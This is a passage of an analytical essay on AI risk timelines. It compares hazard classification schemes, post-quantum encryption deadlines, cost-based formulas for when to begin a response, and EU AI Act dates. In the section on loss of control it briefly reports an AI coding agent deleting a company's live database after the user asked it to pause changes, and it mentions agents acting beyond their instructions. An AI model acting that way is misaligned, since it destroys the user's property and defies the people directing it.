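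Each group is defined by a different kind of boundary. A hazard is short-term if it already exists or is about to, medium-term if it falls within certain years, and long-term if it depends on a kind of system that did not yet exist. Prunkl and Whittlestone had warned about this mixture of time and capability three years earlier. According to *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk*, Amodei described the medium-term group by what AI would be able to do, without giving the years, when he introduced the groups aloud.

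A hazard expected in five years has no obvious place in the written version, because five years is too late for the medium term and the hazard may have nothing to do with autonomy. Amodei acknowledged a different gap when he told the senators that effects on employment "don't fit neatly in one bucket" and probably take a different form in each period. Gradual hazards will often have this problem, because putting each hazard in one period means assuming that it arrives once.

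Amodei extrapolated the estimate of two to three years from growth in the power of AI systems, which he measured by multiplying the number of chips used to train a system, the speed of the chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He said that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that their speed was doubling every one to two years and that algorithms were becoming roughly twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates increase power by a factor of about 6 to 20 each year, or 32 to 8,000 over two to three years.

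That range is very wide, and the calculation doesn't establish how powerful a model would have to be to become dangerous. To judge that, Amodei relied on six months of tests with biosecurity experts. In those tests, 2023 models could supply some of the difficult steps in causing biological harm, but incompletely and unreliably. He concluded that, without added safeguards, there was a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing steps within two to three years.

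The label "medium-term" is out of date, whether or not the biology forecast came true. The period of two to three years from July 2023 ended in July 2026, so anyone who quotes the scheme today without its date will place those hazards more than three years too late. Part of what made the long-term hazards long-term has also happened already, though the scheme gave no date for it. Amodei wrote that most AI systems were passive and "merely converse with users", and he tied his long-term concerns to systems that could act on the world directly. Such systems are now in ordinary commercial use.

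The scheme did help Amodei set priorities. He wanted tests for national security hazards to come first because of their "mix of imminence and severity". He thought long-term risks were too abstract to tackle directly, and suggested that governments practise on nearer ones. This is reasonable if the nearer problems resemble the later ones. A rule requiring developers to test models before release can start with biological misuse and later cover loss of control, but a government would learn little about either hazard from a copyright settlement.

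### Sudden emergencies and slow decline

The UK government sorts hazards mainly by the form of the harm. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines acute risks as discrete events that need a sudden emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. Its examples of chronic risks are climate change, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence".

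Acute risks go into the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The government published the latest edition in July 2026. For each risk, officials describe the worst plausible version and estimate the chance it will happen. They look two years ahead for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, and five years ahead for the rest, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. They convert this estimate into a likelihood score from 1 (less than 0.2%) to 5 (more than 25%).

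The choice of period can change the score. A hazard with a ten-year median and a constant yearly rate has a 13% chance of arriving within two years and a 29% chance within five. Officials would score it 4 if they classed it as malicious and 5 if they didn't. If the hazard followed the narrow bell curve with the same median, the scores would be 1 and 2. Loss of control would be particularly hard to score because an AI system that exceeds its instructions may have no malicious person behind it, but its abilities can change as quickly as any attacker's.

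The scores make different hazards comparable. The register gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen a 5% to 25% chance within five years. Experts gave estimates of at least 10% for 18 areas of AI risk, which would put those areas in the same likelihood band or a higher one. The comparison is rough because the experts' examples of catastrophe had very different thresholds, and the register covers harm to the UK. Still, it suggests that someone should attempt a proper estimate for AI, which the government's method for chronic risks doesn't produce.

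The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 risks. It uses workshops and scenarios, on the grounds that probabilities are less effective for long-lasting problems that affect whole systems. Its AI entry lists disinformation and easier access for malicious users under "short-term trajectories", and job displacement and an AI arms race under "longer-term uncertainties", but gives no years for either heading. A suggested exercise for businesses asks them to imagine a scenario 1 year, 2 to 3 years, 3 to 5 years and 5 to 20 years ahead, but they have to fill in the events themselves.

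Chronic harm can already be happening and an acute disaster can be decades away, but "chronic" is easily confused with "later". The UK Government's web page for the analysis calls it an assessment of "medium to long term risks", although it includes fraud, of which there were an estimated 3.9 million offences in the year to June 2024. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report* discusses AI deepfakes under "Longer Term Challenges", while reporting that they already spread fake news faster than ever. In October 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that criminals were using deepfakes to defraud people (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

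The government connects its two lists partly by requiring officials responsible for an acute risk to show how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new acute risks, including cyberattacks on police systems, water infrastructure, and data centres and other data infrastructure. It linked these attacks to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. AI-assisted intrusion therefore appears twice, as a trend in one document and as several possible emergencies in the other. That seems right, because a company defending its network needs different information from a ministry planning for a city without water.

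The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* contains no loss-of-control scenario. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in February 2026, the security minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), said that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology does include such scenarios. Narayan then announced plans in October for a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, including ones where the agents act beyond their instructions. Preparing for such emergencies makes sense, but the "chronic" label in the government's public guide doesn't suit AI, which can cause sudden emergencies as well as slow damage.

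### Urgency without dates

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report published in November 2026 for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh avoid defining the long term by leaving it out. They ask two questions about each situation. Ó hÉigeartaigh had described the divide between near-term and long-term researchers with Stephen Cave in 2019, so the omission may be deliberate.

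One scheme sorts hazards by urgency and severity. Urgency depends on how often harm already occurs, how fast it can spread and how long people have to intervene. Severity depends on how many people the consequences could affect, how long they could last and whether anyone could reverse them. Together, these two assessments lead to four kinds of response.

| | Consequences limited and easier to correct | Consequences widespread and hard to reverse |
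|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before release and keep the means to intervene afterwards |
| **Less urgent** | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

This scheme gives a government a type of action for each hazard, which a rank such as "8th" or a label such as "chronic" does not. A bank and a telephone company can share reports of a new scam within hours. A labour ministry can track employment by age and occupation and adjust its training programmes in response. For dangerous AI models, the measures include testing before release, delaying release if the results are bad, and ensuring that people can take over or shut down the system.

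Qiao and colleagues also expect hazards to move between categories. A danger seen only in laboratory tests can become more urgent as the ability spreads, and better safeguards can return a hazard to routine management. They therefore recommend regular reviews, which a label such as "long-term" doesn't encourage.

The scheme's main weakness is its lack of numerical thresholds. The paper describes its judgments as qualitative comparisons based on public evidence. Two ministries could therefore agree on every fact about a hazard and still put it in different categories, each choosing the one whose response it already preferred. Thresholds would still require judgment, but they would make it harder to move a hazard to a category with a less demanding response without explaining why.

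Urgency also combines how common a harm is so far, how quickly it might spread and how much time there would be to intervene, and these can conflict. Harm from a runaway AI system is rare so far, which suggests low urgency, but once it began it might spread quickly and leave little time to intervene, which suggests high urgency. The scheme has no rule for weighing these factors against each other. Neither question covers how likely the harm is, so a remote catastrophe and a probable one of the same size could get the same answer on consequences.

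Evidence about how often harm occurs is also uneven. Qiao and colleagues cite an OECD monitor that found about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in media reports in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, then more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. They caution that these totals measure news coverage and can shift when the monitor changes how it collects reports. Anyone who judges urgency from incident counts will probably underrate gradual hazards, because the news covers a deepfake of a politician the same day but doesn't cover a graduate who fails to get an interview.

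Judging how long people have to intervene still requires some idea of when the harm will become serious or irreversible. That estimate has to come from a forecast, and forecasts of AI are uncertain.

### Four hazards in four schemes

The table below shows where four hazards fall in each scheme. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from the scheme's categories, and placements without one come directly from the source. The Forum's list has no item for any of the four, so its column uses the closest item for each.

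| Hazard | Calendar years (January 2026) | Dates and capabilities (July 2023) | Acute or chronic (UK, 2025–26) | Urgency and consequences (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | Crime and illicit economic activity: 29th to 2036* | Short-term* | Chronic, as part of AI-assisted fraud | Respond quickly* |
| AI-assisted intrusion | Cyber insecurity: 9th for 2026, 6th to 2028* | Medium-term (two to three years) | Both: attacks are acute, the trend is chronic | Respond quickly, or test before release if the target is critical* |
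| Fewer jobs for young workers | Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment: 13th to 2028* | No single group | Chronic, under "longer-term uncertainties" | Monitor over the long term |
| Loss of control | Adverse outcomes of AI: 8th for 2026, 30th to 2028, 5th to 2036* | Long-term, without a date | AI in general is chronic; a separate register covers loss of control | Test before release |

Voice-clone fraud gets the widest range of labels but probably causes the least real disagreement, since everyone involved would accept that it is happening now. The Forum ranks it low because respondents were comparing all crime with war and extreme weather. The UK calls it chronic because it consists of many small crimes rather than a single emergency. Neither label is a reason to delay action. A bank deciding whether to add an identity check would learn more from its own losses last month than from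 any of the first three columns.

For AI-assisted intrusion, much of the apparent disagreement comes from the dates of the documents. Amodei's "medium-term" meant mid-2025 to mid-2026, which fits quite well with the UK register adding new cyberattack risks in July 2026. The rest of the disagreement depends on the target. *Cyber chief* (2026), a November news release from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Intruders already use AI against ordinary companies, so "AI-assisted intrusion" is a present hazard for a retailer but one expected by 2028 for a power station. A single table row or register entry will be wrong for one of them.

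Young workers' jobs raise a different difficulty, because the schemes cover different stages of the same harm. Companies can stop hiring beginners well before unemployment rises across the economy. Qiao and colleagues cite a fall in youth employment in South Korea, though the study they rely on can't separate AI's effect from other causes. The UK's "longer-term uncertainties" refers to the larger disruption that might follow. The timing also depends on place. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, an essay on AI policy in Africa, count labour displacement among the harms already present there and argue that African governments can't treat AI safety as a luxury for later. Amodei's refusal to choose one group looks like the best answer of the four, but he offered no alternative. A more useful entry would give separate dates for reduced hiring, lower pay and mass unemployment.

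The schemes disagree even about what loss of control is. It can mean anything from an AI agent doing damage by ignoring an instruction to a system more capable than people that nobody can stop. Agents already do the first kind of damage, and a company can usually recover from it. In July 2025, according to Qiao and colleagues, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. A system that nobody can stop does not exist yet, its arrival date is disputed, and recovery might be impossible. People who call loss of control "long-term" generally mean such a system, while Narayan's emergency team would have to deal with incidents much closer to the database deletion.

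Averaging the smaller incidents and the larger danger into the medium term would be a mistake, because the incidents need quick reporting and repair, while the larger danger needs tests before anyone releases the system. The incidents might also give some warning of the larger danger, but only if the people who record them share their findings with those who run the tests. This sharing is more important because the UK currently spreads the work across a public register, an analysis of chronic risks and a department's own register.

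Splitting hazards in this way would settle many of the disagreements in the table, but it would still leave out how long a response takes to work. Suppose officials expect a hazard at the end of the UK's two-year period for malicious risks. If the response takes 18 months, they have six months to decide. If it takes three years, they were already a year late when the hazard first entered the assessment. The scheme from Qiao and colleagues comes closest to addressing this because it includes how long people have to intervene, but it doesn't compare that time with how long the intervention takes.

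## Calculating when a response has to begin

A response has to begin at least one lead time before the hazard arrives. Estimating the lead time and the arrival date is harder than subtracting one from the other. The lead time covers much more than installation.

For example, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, sets deadlines for replacing the US government's encryption. Each federal agency had 30 days to name someone to run the change, and the budget office had 90 days to issue guidance. A pilot project has until the end of 2027, and the most important systems have until the end of 2030 to adopt a new way of exchanging keys. That is four and a half years after the order was signed, even though standards for the new encryption already existed.

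Sarma and colleagues accept that labour policy can follow observed job losses, but point out that retraining capacity, portable benefits and money for unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. A government that starts this work after layoffs begin will have little to offer the first people who lose their jobs.

### Mosca's inequality

Most online traffic depends on public-key encryption, which rests on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. No quantum computer can do this yet. But the damage can begin before such a computer exists, because spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it later, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

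The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to change the systems, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the current encryption. If *x* + *y* > *z*, it is already too late to protect everything. A message sent just before the change, *y* years from now, must stay secret for another *x* years, so the old encryption has to hold for *x* + *y* years. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, therefore wanted systems that keep long-term secrets to change sooner than others.

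For records that must stay secret for ten years, *x* is 10. Counting from the end of 2026, the federal deadline makes *y* four years, so *x* + *y* is 14 and the old encryption has to hold until the end of 2040. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the previous target, set in 2022, was 2035, which would have required the old encryption to hold until 2045.

Other organisations have chosen different dates. Google aims to finish in 2029, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027. The US standards institute, NIST, will not disallow the vulnerable methods under its standards until after 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026).

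| Change complete by | Old encryption must hold until: data secret for 1 year | Data secret for 10 years | Data secret for 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2037 | Mid-2052 |
| 2029 (Google) | 2030 | 2039 | 2054 |
| End of 2030 (US federal key exchange) | End of 2031 | End of 2040 | End of 2055 |
| End of 2035 (NIST cut-off) | End of 2036 | End of 2045 | End of 2060 |

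Even when it is too late to protect every message, migrating sooner protects more of them. The excess, *x* + *y* − *z*, is the number of years' worth of recorded messages that an adversary could read while they still mattered. Suppose someone breaks the encryption at the end of 2035, so *z* is nine. With ten-year secrets, both plans fail Mosca's test. The excess would be five years with the 2030 deadline, covering everything sent from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, and ten years with the 2035 target.

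The order gives agencies an extra year, until the end of 2031, to replace digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. The later deadline fits the inequality because a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so *x* is close to zero for most signatures. Replacing signatures also seems to take longer. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a finding by MITRE, a US research organisation, that products with the new key exchange are already shipping while signatures lag behind.

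The least reliable number is *z*. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* quotes an April 2015 forecast in which Mosca gave a quantum computer a 1 in 7 chance of breaking some fundamental public-key method by 2026 and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031. The first date has nearly passed without a break. Taken at face value, the forecast now implies a chance of 5 in 12, or about 42%, by 2031. If the break came at the end of 2031, the federal deadline would protect only secrets that expire within a year.

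### When AI changes the arrival date

Any advance that breaks the encryption counts towards *z*, including better mathematics found by an AI system. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up the change, citing AI companies' discoveries about encryption now in use. Constantin reports that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic made the discoveries and that the companies won't publish their methods.

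Outsiders therefore can't put a new number on *z*. American agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", and people familiar with the work told the Financial Times that it did not break RSA-2048, an encryption standard used in online finance, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Britain's NCSC called for urgent action, but on its existing timetable. The best public clue may be that the two companies that know most have given themselves about seven months to make the change. However, their deadline could also be short because the change is easier for them, since they run newer software than most ministries.

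The new encryption may not be permanent either. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a method for attacking two of the replacement standards with a quantum computer. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that three accompanying papers support the security of this kind of encryption. Still, Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Security specialists now recommend building systems whose encryption is easy to replace. In Mosca's inequality, cutting *y* by a year has the same effect as adding a year to *z*, and an organisation has far more control over *y*.

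Few AI hazards have a secrecy period, so for most of them *x* is zero and the test is whether the lead time exceeds the time until the hazard arrives. Openly released AI models are a partial exception because nobody can recall the copies. A model that is harmless today stays available to anyone who later works out how to make it dangerous.

### The cheapest date to be ready

Mosca's inequality treats *z* as a known number. When the arrival date is uncertain, a planner has to weigh the loss from being ready too early against the loss from being ready too late. Suppose the loss is *c* for each year the response is ready before the hazard arrives, and *D* for each year it is late. Let F(*r*) be the probability that the hazard arrives by date *r*.

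Consider putting off readiness by one day past *r*. If the hazard hasn't arrived by then, which has probability 1 − F(*r*), the delay saves a day's worth of *c*. If it has arrived, the delay costs a day's worth of *D*. Putting it off is worthwhile as long as *c*(1 − F(*r*)) is greater than *D*F(*r*). The cheapest date is where the two are equal, which gives

F(*r*) = *c* / (*c* + *D*).

Shops use the same formula to decide how much perishable stock to order. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, *c*/(*c* + *D*) is 10%, so the response should be ready by the date when the chance that the hazard has arrived reaches 10%.

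For the hypothetical banks described earlier, being early costs $2 million a month and being late costs $3 million, so *c*/(*c* + *D*) is 2/5. They should be ready by the 40% date, which isn't much before the median.

The table shows the formula's results for the earlier constant-rate and bell-curve forecasts, using a lead time of three years. Both forecasts have a median of ten years.

| Late cost compared with early cost | Be ready by | Constant rate: ready in | Constant rate: begin | Bell curve: ready in | Bell curve: begin |
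|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 40% date | 7.4 years | In 4.4 years | 9.5 years | In 6.5 years |
| 9 times | 10% date | 1.5 years | 1.5 years ago | 7.4 years | In 4.4 years |
| 99 times | 1% date | 2 months | 2.9 years ago | 5.3 years | In 2.3 years |
| 999 times | 0.1% date | 5 days | 3 years ago | 3.8 years | In 0.8 years |

With a ninefold cost ratio, the first forecaster is already a year and a half late, while the second can wait about 4.4 years. The first should begin at once, because the response would take three years to be ready, the chance of arrival by then is 19%, and any further delay would raise it.

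A ministry that can watch for the hazard can check each year how likely the hazard is to arrive within one lead time, and begin when that chance reaches *c*/(*c* + *D*), instead of fixing the date today. This gives nearly the same answer for the bell curve but can give a very different one for the constant rate, because the three-year chance stays at 19% for as long as nothing happens. That is above a threshold of 10%, so the work should begin now. But it is below the 40% threshold, so a ministry facing the milder cost ratio does best to wait for the hazard to appear, begin then and accept three years of losses.

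Waiting for a hazard to arrive before responding works only if someone notices when it does. A bank sees fraud in its accounts within weeks, but a gradual hazard may do damage for years before anyone agrees that it has started. Those years have to be added to the lead time.

### Very large losses

If *D* is large enough, the formula seems to justify any spending immediately. If a catastrophe would cost a thousand times as much as the precaution, the readiness date moves to the 0.1% point, which is less than a week away under a constant rate. Sarma and colleagues object to arguments for planning on short timelines for the same reason: people can use a huge potential loss to defend every additional safety measure.

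If AI that transforms society arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, the result could be chaotic regulation and dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will apparently have lost little, because its testing laboratories, trained staff and monitoring will be useful anyway.

Money spent on a speculative danger, however, is not available for a present one. Early rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source development and prevent people from using current AI for defence. These drawbacks are easy to underrate because they are spread out and come later, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued, so *c* in the formula is probably higher than the budgeted amount.

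*D* is also easy to exaggerate, because it covers only the harm that the response would prevent, minus the cost of running it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion a year and a licensing scheme costs $1 billion a year. Using the full trillion as *D* puts the readiness date at the 0.1% point. But if the scheme would prevent only 0.2% of the harm, or $2 billion a year, *D* is $1 billion after subtracting the scheme's cost. The threshold is then 50%, so the scheme can wait until the median date. The case for urgent action therefore depends on how well the proposed measure would work, as well as on how bad the catastrophe would be.

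Estimates of *D* for severe AI harms are scarce. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for AI. Such prices would be rough, but comparing several insurers' prices for the same scenario would at least show how much their estimates differ.

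The formula also assumes that losses build up steadily after the hazard arrives, but an engineered pandemic could do most of its damage at once. If being unprepared when the hazard arrives costs a single sum *K*, readiness is worth paying for once the yearly chance of arrival exceeds *c*/*K*. If *K* is 100 times *c*, the threshold is 1% a year. The constant-rate forecast is already above that, at 6.7%. The bell curve reaches it after about five years, so work with a three-year lead time should begin in about two years.

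Sarma and colleagues resolve the argument by looking for measures that are worth having no matter when AI transforms society, such as expertise in testing AI systems and ways of tracking their capabilities. If such a measure pays for itself before the hazard arrives, *c* is zero or less and the exact arrival date hardly matters. Strict safety requirements, however, make sense mainly if the hazard is close, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to state that assumption openly and revisit it.

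They make one exception to this balance, for security measures. They recommend planning on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared does far more harm than building testing facilities too soon. This argument is persuasive for testing facilities, which are relatively cheap and useful anyway, but less so for a measure that would close down a whole area of research.

### Waiting to learn

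There is a stronger argument for delay than saving *c*. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development can't be undone, while leaving the land alone keeps both choices open until people know more about what it is worth. They showed that a planner who only compares average costs and benefits will develop too readily, because that comparison leaves out the value of being able to decide later, which economists call option value.

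Suppose a government could spend $100 million now on a defence that it can't resell. There is a 40% chance that the hazard is real, in which case the defence would prevent $300 million of harm, so spending now has an expected gain of $20 million. Suppose also that research will settle within a year whether the hazard is real. If the government waits, it can spend only if the hazard is real, but $50 million of the harm would happen in the meantime. It would then have a 40% chance of gaining $150 million, for an expected gain of $60 million, which is $40 million more than from spending now. Spending now would be better if the year's delay let more than $150 million of harm happen.

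Option value favours whichever choice people can reverse, so both sides of the AI debate can use it. Companies can't recover the money they spent complying with a rule if the government later repeals it, which is a reason to delay regulation. There is also a reason to delay the open release of a model, because nobody can take it back afterwards. In Arrow and Fisher's own example, option value favoured caution because the developer's choice was the irreversible one.

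The argument also requires that people learn something by waiting, in time to act. David Collingridge doubted this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which described the dilemma that a technology's harms tend to become clear only once the technology is hard to change. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

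So far the lead time has been fixed at three years, but the dilemma implies that if a technology becomes more entrenched, the lead time grows while people wait. If the lead time grows by six months each year, the forecaster with the bell curve, who could have waited 4.4 years, has to begin in about three.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can act on what they learn. The encryption timetable includes such a measure. Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. The rule stops the replacement job from growing, however far off the break turns out to be, but it doesn't replace anything already installed.

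### Two models of how fast to adopt

Economists have modeled this choice for technologies such as AI and reached opposite results. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model a new technology that raises productivity in many sectors but could turn out to cause a disaster through misuse. Society learns over time whether the danger is real, and some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. In the model, the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as time passes without a disaster.

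They also found that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, one that improves faster can do more damage by the time people understand it. Unregulated companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough, since some uses are more dangerous than others.

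In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans instead assumes that regulators learn about harms by seeing people use the technology, so slow adoption also means slow learning. This generally favours faster adoption, which reveals problems sooner so that regulators can respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger when people can stop using the technology if it goes wrong.

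Neither model includes data showing which assumption holds for AI, and the answer probably differs between hazards. Voice-cloning fraud fits Gans's model better, because banks learned about it from real cases and can change their procedures. AI help with making a pathogen fits Acemoglu and Lensman's model better, because researchers can test an AI system for it before the system is released, and waiting to learn from real use could mean learning from an outbreak.

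Gans's argument also depends on lead time. Finding a harm a year earlier is useful if regulators can respond in months. If they need three years, wider adoption exposes more people to the harm in the meantime. Releasing a system to a small group of users reveals some harms while exposing fewer people, though it may miss harms that appear only when millions of people use the system.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

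Waiting is unlikely to produce a precise date for the arrival of AI that transforms society. In Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, so planners should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. In August 2026 he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

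Well-known forecasters often have broad ranges too, even if the public remembers one year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for forecasting early dates, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at almost every mental task, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have done so by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range extends past 2050. He puts the chance that it arrives during the current presidential term at 28%, the next at 35%, the one after at 13%, and later terms at 24%. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

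Ord warns against two common mistakes. Officials may treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date suits them. A mayor would make this mistake by hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. Officials may also wait for the uncertainty to clear, but Ord thinks that will happen only when the events have already arrived and only blunt, hasty responses are left.

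Ord's first recommendation is to hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. The readiness formula supports this whenever being late is worse than being early. If being late is nine times as bad, a response has to be ready by the date at which Ord gives a 10% chance of arrival, about three years after his essay. Any response that takes three years or more therefore has to begin immediately, even though his median is 2038.

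His second recommendation is to keep some work that takes years to produce results, such as training researchers or founding a new field. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have real influence and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. On that calculation alone, a five-year project needs to be only 25% better than one with immediate results. Ord adds that work done now may be more valuable because fewer people are doing it, which weakens the case for slow projects. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for timelines.

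If arrival is as late as 2035, the leading companies, the main AI techniques and the government in Washington could also have changed. Ord therefore wants less work tailored to the present situation and more openness to policies that look politically impossible today. This is hard to combine with hedging against early arrival, which calls for measures that today's governments would accept.

That tension is easier to manage across many organisations than within one, and Ord mostly applies the idea of a mixed portfolio to society as a whole. He thinks governments, civil society and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival. People who already work on AI safety may have gone too far, from hedging against early arrival to betting on it, though he isn't sure because it is hard to know about all their work.

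## How laws and company safety rules set their timing

Lawmakers and companies mostly decide when a safety measure starts in one of four ways. They name a date, which requires no evidence about AI; set a limit on something easy to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model; wait for tests to show that a model has a dangerous ability; or wait for the harm to appear in statistics, which can happen only after the harm has begun.

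### Fixed dates in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, set strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and applied lighter rules to others. A general-purpose model can write a poem or screen a job applicant, so it had no obvious place in the draft. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal. The member governments and the European Parliament added a separate chapter for general-purpose models before the EU published the final Act in July 2024.

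In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The current dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Rule | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as on social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
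| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The high-risk duties were central to the 2021 proposal, but they will now start more than two years after the duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added late. Much of this gap is due to technical standards. The Act requires companies to manage risks and check the quality of their data, but leaves most of the detail to standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law.

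The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write the high-risk standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. For general-purpose models, the Commission pointed developers to a code of practice instead. Following the code doesn't give a company the same legal presumption as following the standards, but the code was ready a month before the duties began.

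Official reasons for the delay included missing standards and difficulty in setting up national enforcement. Lawmakers also wanted to support companies while keeping the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on its June vote for the amendment.

The case for the delay is reasonable but incomplete. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what regulators would accept, and some would have paid for the wrong checks. But biased hiring software harms job applicants whether or not a standard exists, and they will wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. Companies that prepared for August 2026 also paid early for compliance work that their competitors can now postpone.

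Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects for the opposite reason and thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too heavy. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only give Brussels more time, and any duties that are too heavy now will be just as heavy in December 2027.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against loosening AI rules to win a technological race. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so any lead a country gains by dropping safeguards is likely to be brief. Abiri considers the three periods in Amodei's 2023 testimony and concludes that deregulation makes countries less secure in each. The argument applies only partly to the Omnibus, which postpones duties without abolishing them. Abiri's claim that clear rules help investment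 by reducing uncertainty is more relevant, since a company that has seen one deadline postponed may delay spending in the hope that the next will be too.

The new dates could have the same problem as the old ones. If companies need a year to put a standard into practice, the remaining standards for high-risk uses would have to appear by the end of 2026. A deadline set at, say, twelve months after the last standard would avoid this problem, but it would also need a final date so that a slow committee couldn't postpone the law indefinitely.

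The ban on nudification apps moved much faster. These apps turn ordinary photographs into realistic sexual images of real people. Parliament voted for the ban in June 2026, and it took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the ban covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

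A ban like this can start quickly because a company doesn't need a long technical standard to know that it must stop selling a product. The EU allowed six months between the vote and the ban taking effect, but it took about seven years to reach that decision after DeepNude, an app of this kind, caused a public scandal in 2019. The date was easy to choose, and a much earlier one would have been better.

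### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has a different kind of timing rule. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can argue that their model is an exception.

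A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the tokens in its training data (words or pieces of words). Consider an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

This model falls just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same data, it would be just above.

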